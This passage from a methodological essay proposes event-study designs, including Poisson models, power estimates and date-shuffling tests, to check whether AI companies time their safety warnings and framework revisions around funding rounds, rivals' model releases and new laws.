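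A company that pays for a takeover with its own shares benefits if its share price is high while the two sides agree how many shares to exchange. Ahern and Sosyura (2014), in *Who Writes the News?*, found that such companies put out substantially more news between the start of talks and the deal becoming public, and that their share prices rose briefly while the terms were being set. Ahern and Sosyura had pointed out in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Stock Prices?* (2012) that US law generally does not require a company to disclose every important event when it happens, which leaves companies a lot of freedom to choose when to release news.

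Merger talks, like private funding talks, are usually secret. In a study of 381 cash mergers described by Stanford University's business school, researchers assumed that talks took place in the three months before the announcement. The same assumption would work for funding rounds, though imperfectly. If the talks took five months, the first two would count as ordinary time, and any effect would look smaller than it was.

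*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2014) has the best design. Chief executives often receive shares that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Companies had fixed these dates three to seven years earlier, so the dates had little to do with events that month. Chief executives were 23 percentage points more likely to sell shares in a vesting month.

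Edmans and colleagues found that in those months companies released about 5% more discretionary news, such as announcements about products and clients. News that companies had less choice about releasing, such as earnings, did not increase. If the companies had simply been busier, both kinds should have increased.

### A design for AI companies

A similar study of AI companies would have four steps:

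1. Collect every dated statement from a fixed list of sources, such as company websites, shareholder letters and testimony, and record the audience for each.
2. Code each passage as a safety commitment, a capability claim, a risk warning, or more than one of these. The coders should not see the dates, and a second person should code a sample to check that they agree.
3. Have someone who has not seen the statements build a calendar of funding rounds, stages of legislation and rivals' releases.
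4. Count each kind of statement for each company, audience and month.

The first step rules out collections of embarrassing examples, such as *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies. The list could suggest cases to investigate, but it leaves out the occasions on which companies were consistent, so nobody can use it to calculate how often they are inconsistent.

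For the analysis, researchers could use a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts of events. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used one to test whether published research changed its use of legally regulated variables after new laws. A version for warnings would be

log(expected warnings) = log(documents) + company effect + month effect + Σ βₖDₖ

Here Dₖ equals 1 if the month is k months after one of the company's funding rounds and 0 otherwise. A negative k means the round is still to come. If β₋₂ is 0.4, the company issues about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as many warnings two months before a round as it would in an ordinary month.

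The company effect accounts for some companies always warning more than others. The month effect removes whatever affected every company at once, such as a widely reported accident. The number of documents accounts for companies that publish a lot, but including it can also hide a rise in warnings. If a company doubles its output of every kind before a funding round, it issues twice as many warnings, but its rate per document does not change. Researchers should therefore run the model with and without this term.

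Month effects make laws harder to study. If a law applies to every company from the same day, researchers cannot use the model to separate its effect from that of anything else that happened that month. A law that covers only large developers is easier to study because researchers can compare them with small ones.

The separate βs show whether statements changed before or after an event. A rise in warnings before a funding round fits the advertising theory better than a rise afterwards. The βs can also show whether a company said more in total or only changed the timing of its announcements. In the vesting study, discretionary news was lower than usual in the months before and after the vesting month, and the two dips together were slightly larger than the rise in the vesting month itself. Companies may therefore have shifted news into that month rather than created more of it. News that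 companies had less discretion over also dipped in the neighbouring months, so deliberate delay is probably not the whole explanation.

Changes to safety frameworks would make a good second outcome to measure, because they affect what a company has promised rather than just how often it mentions danger. Zhu lists the dates of 19 labelled revisions by seven companies. xAI made one on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frameworks took effect. The timing suggests the law may have prompted the revision, since lawmakers had set the date months earlier and without regard to xAI's plans. But 19 revisions, eight of them Anthropic's, are too few for a model with many terms.

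### How large an effect one company could reveal

Even a company that makes frequent statements provides less evidence than one might expect. Suppose a company issues 96 warnings over 48 months and raises money eight times, with a three-month window for each round. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 24 months, or half the period. If fundraising had no effect on when the company issued warnings, about 48 of them should fall inside the windows.

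To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need approximately

ln(inside ÷ outside) = 2.8 × √(1/inside + 1/outside)

Both sides equal about 0.60 when 62 warnings fall inside the windows and 34 outside. The company would therefore have to issue warnings about 1.8 times as often during funding windows as at other times for the study to reliably detect a difference. If the true increase were 50%, which most critics would consider large, the study would detect it only about half the time.

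Real warnings also come in bunches, since one essay can lead to a week of interviews. If bunching doubled the variance of the counts, the company would have to issue warnings roughly 2.4 times as often for a test to detect the increase. Finding no significant increase at one company would therefore be weak evidence that funding has no influence.

Studying more companies would help, but there are few to add. Detecting a 20% increase would take about ten companies with records like this one, even without bunching. Detecting a 5% increase, the size that Edmans and colleagues found, would take roughly 140. Their study used more than 57,000 monthly observations of listed companies.

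### Crowded calendars and shuffled dates

Another problem is that something financially important is nearly always happening at a leading AI company. According to Zhu's dates, Anthropic revised its safety framework four times in the first half of 2026, on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Each revision came within 30 days of the February funding round, Amazon's and Google's investments in April, or the May round.

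That is weak evidence of a pattern, because the periods within 30 days of those investments cover 160 of the 181 days from January to June. If Anthropic had picked the four revision dates at random, all four would have fallen within 30 days of an investment about 61% of the time.

Rivals' releases are just as close together. The release calendar that Borri and colleagues used includes 23 July, 12 September, 22 October and 27 December 2024. Windows of 30 days either side of these dates cover all but five days of the second half of 2024. The calendar was similarly busy around the fortnight in June 2026 that attracted so much suspicion.

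A company can publish a safety statement on the same day as a rival's announcement without responding to it. Meta published its revised safety framework on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, but Meta could hardly have written more than 40 pages in response that day.

Shuffling the dates, as Andrews and Farboodi did with model releases, helps show whether a pattern could easily be due to chance. Zhu used the same idea to compare companies' accounts of their framework revisions. Three of the eight accounts were narratives and five were itemized lists, and the narratives left more changes unannounced. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight accounts "narrative", 13% produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

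For funding rounds, researchers would move the windows to random dates several thousand times, keeping realistic gaps between them, and calculate how often the random windows contain at least as many warnings as the real ones.

In the invented example, the simple formula would give a probability below 1% of getting a result as extreme as 62 warnings inside the windows by chance. But if 400 of 5,000 shuffled calendars also had at least 62 warnings inside the windows, the probability would be 8%. The estimates differ because the formula treats each warning as independent, while the shuffled calendars keep the warnings in their original bunches.

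Researchers can run a similar check using dates when nothing important happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) looked for sudden changes in the relationship between AI innovation and the public response to it during 2022. Four of the twelve months contained a milestone, such as the launch of ChatGPT. The largest apparent change was in February, which had no milestone, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th. Researchers who tested only the milestone months might have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect.

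Testing many events also makes false positives more likely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tested whether reports of incidents involving self-driving cars changed after 17 events, such as fatal crashes and regulators' decisions. If none of the events has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive in 17 independent tests at the 5% level is 58%. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 17 results was significant.

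### When a stronger model explains everything

Comparing the real dates with randomly shuffled ones can show that warnings cluster around funding rounds more than chance would predict, but not that the funding caused the warnings. Both may follow from a company training a much stronger model. A sincere executive would then have more to worry about and would probably say so, while investors would become more interested and rivals would hurry to release something better. A strategic executive would issue a warning at the same time because the new model makes warnings good publicity, so the timing would be the same in either case.

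The Mythos announcement fits both accounts. Anthropic warned about the model in early April 2026, received new money from Amazon and Google later that month, and closed its $65 billion round in May. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but Ding notes the programme had been running since February.

Rivals can react to progress without a safety warning. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it had begun a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If OpenAI had heard the same news in a safety warning, a researcher using an event study might have concluded that the warning prompted the effort.

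Researchers could adjust for the strength of each company's models, but public test scores arrive too late, because executives and prospective investors may see a new model months before outsiders can test it. Lang and Lundholm faced a similar problem, since a company that expects good results has honest reasons both to talk more and to sell shares. They adjusted for the companies' future earnings as well as their current ones. A study of AI companies could likewise adjust for the scores of models released over the following six months, though scores only crudely measure what frightened or excited the people who saw the models early.

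News coverage can also distort the results. Reporters ask executives about AI's dangers during the peaks in risk coverage that Shen traced to policy news, so executives talk about them more, whether or not they want to.

This is also a reason not to collect the statements from news archives. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes how, after the driverless taxi company Cruise had to suspend its service in October 2023, a database built from news reports showed more incidents because journalists were writing about Cruise. In California's official records, Cruise's collisions had dropped almost to zero.

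### Separating money from progress

Vesting dates are useful because nobody chose them with that month's news in mind. Funding rounds are much less useful, since companies prefer to raise money after a success. The $30 billion that Google promised Anthropic for meeting performance targets has the same problem, because it would arrive when Anthropic was doing well. A payment due on a date fixed years in advance would be better. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers may also be able to use the dates when its executives and staff become free to sell theirs.

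If a company's warnings increased around dates like these, progress in AI would be a poor explanation, and money would probably have influenced the timing. But the executives in the vesting study only had to choose when to speak, and could do so without saying anything false. Someone who is truly afraid of AI could also hold back a warning until it was most useful to the company.

Share sale dates are harder to use because the law restricts publicity before a sale, and *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* notes that the start of the restricted period is deliberately vague.

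A rival's surprise release changes the competitive pressure on a company without changing its own models. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed about as well as leading American models at a small fraction of their training cost. If American companies had made bolder claims or weakened their promises soon afterwards, competition would have been a plausible cause.

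Even here, the date is debatable. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) used 27 January, because wider public attention did not peak until then. An OpenAI statement from 23 January would come before the event by that date but after it by the earlier one. President Trump also took office on the 20th, so an American company had more than one reason to change its tone that week. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an event study of how markets react to model releases, repeated its estimates with adjustments for surprise, market volatility and the tone of the news. A study of statements could make the same adjustments.

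The release of R1 gave executives new information as well as a new competitor, so their reaction to it would not reveal what they had believed. Anyone could now download a powerful model, and a sincere executive might have concluded that the danger had grown, or that holding back alone had become pointless. Still, evidence that companies weaken their promises after rivals' releases would help outsiders judge whether a promise will survive competition, whatever the executives thought.

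Statements by experts with no stake in the companies can show how much of a change comes from public news about AI. Suppose a company's warnings rise from two a month to three during its funding windows, while independent scientists' warnings rise from four to five, an increase of 25%. The same increase would take the company's warnings to only 2.5 a month, so its three warnings are 20% more than public news explains.

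*Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with those that experts consider most important, and found little relationship between them. It made this comparison at a single point in time, so researchers would have to measure the gap repeatedly to learn whether funding widens it.

Statements by experts and executives would be easier to compare if they were made in similar settings. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, where company leaders and their critics answer the same interviewer. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The dates of funding rounds at guests' companies would be fairly easy to add to data like these, though executives may choose to appear when they have something to promote.

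Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. Comparing executives with outside experts does not solve this problem. An executive who has seen an alarming unreleased model has an honest reason to become more worried before the experts do. If the experts raise similar concerns once they can test the model, private knowledge is a good explanation for the earlier warning. If they do not, the executive may have exaggerated or may be more easily frightened.

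Comparing a company's statements to different audiences avoids some of these difficulties, because the company has the same models at any given time. If its warnings to investors increased before funding rounds but its warnings to lawmakers did not, a stronger model would not explain the difference. Researchers would first have to allow for the vocabulary usually used with each audience. Wilfley and colleagues found the word "ethics" or a variant in 17.2% of OpenAI's research publications but only 3.8% of its web articles, which may reflect what academics expect to read rather than financial incentives.

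A company that emphasizes different concerns to investors than to lawmakers might still be honest with both. Investors may ask about catastrophe because it could destroy their investment, while lawmakers may be more interested in jobs or child safety.

Registering the analysis in advance would address another weakness, the researcher's freedom to choose among many versions of the test. Three possible dates for each round, three window lengths, three kinds of statement and three audiences give 81 possible analyses, and about four of them should be significant at the 5% level by chance. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) preregistered its comparison of petitions before and after a new AI tool. For AI companies, it would be best to register a study of future statements, because anyone who follows the industry already has some idea of what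 past ones look like.

The registered plan could also say which result would support which explanation. For warnings around a funding round, the predictions might be:

| Explanation | Company's warnings to investors | Company's warnings to lawmakers | Outside experts' warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising to investors | Rise before the round | Little change | Little change |
| A stronger unreleased model | Rise | Rise | Rise once they can test it |
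| A wave of public concern | Rise | Rise | Rise at the same time |

A result matching the first row would be the best evidence so far that fundraising affects what AI companies say about danger, but it would not show that the warnings were insincere.
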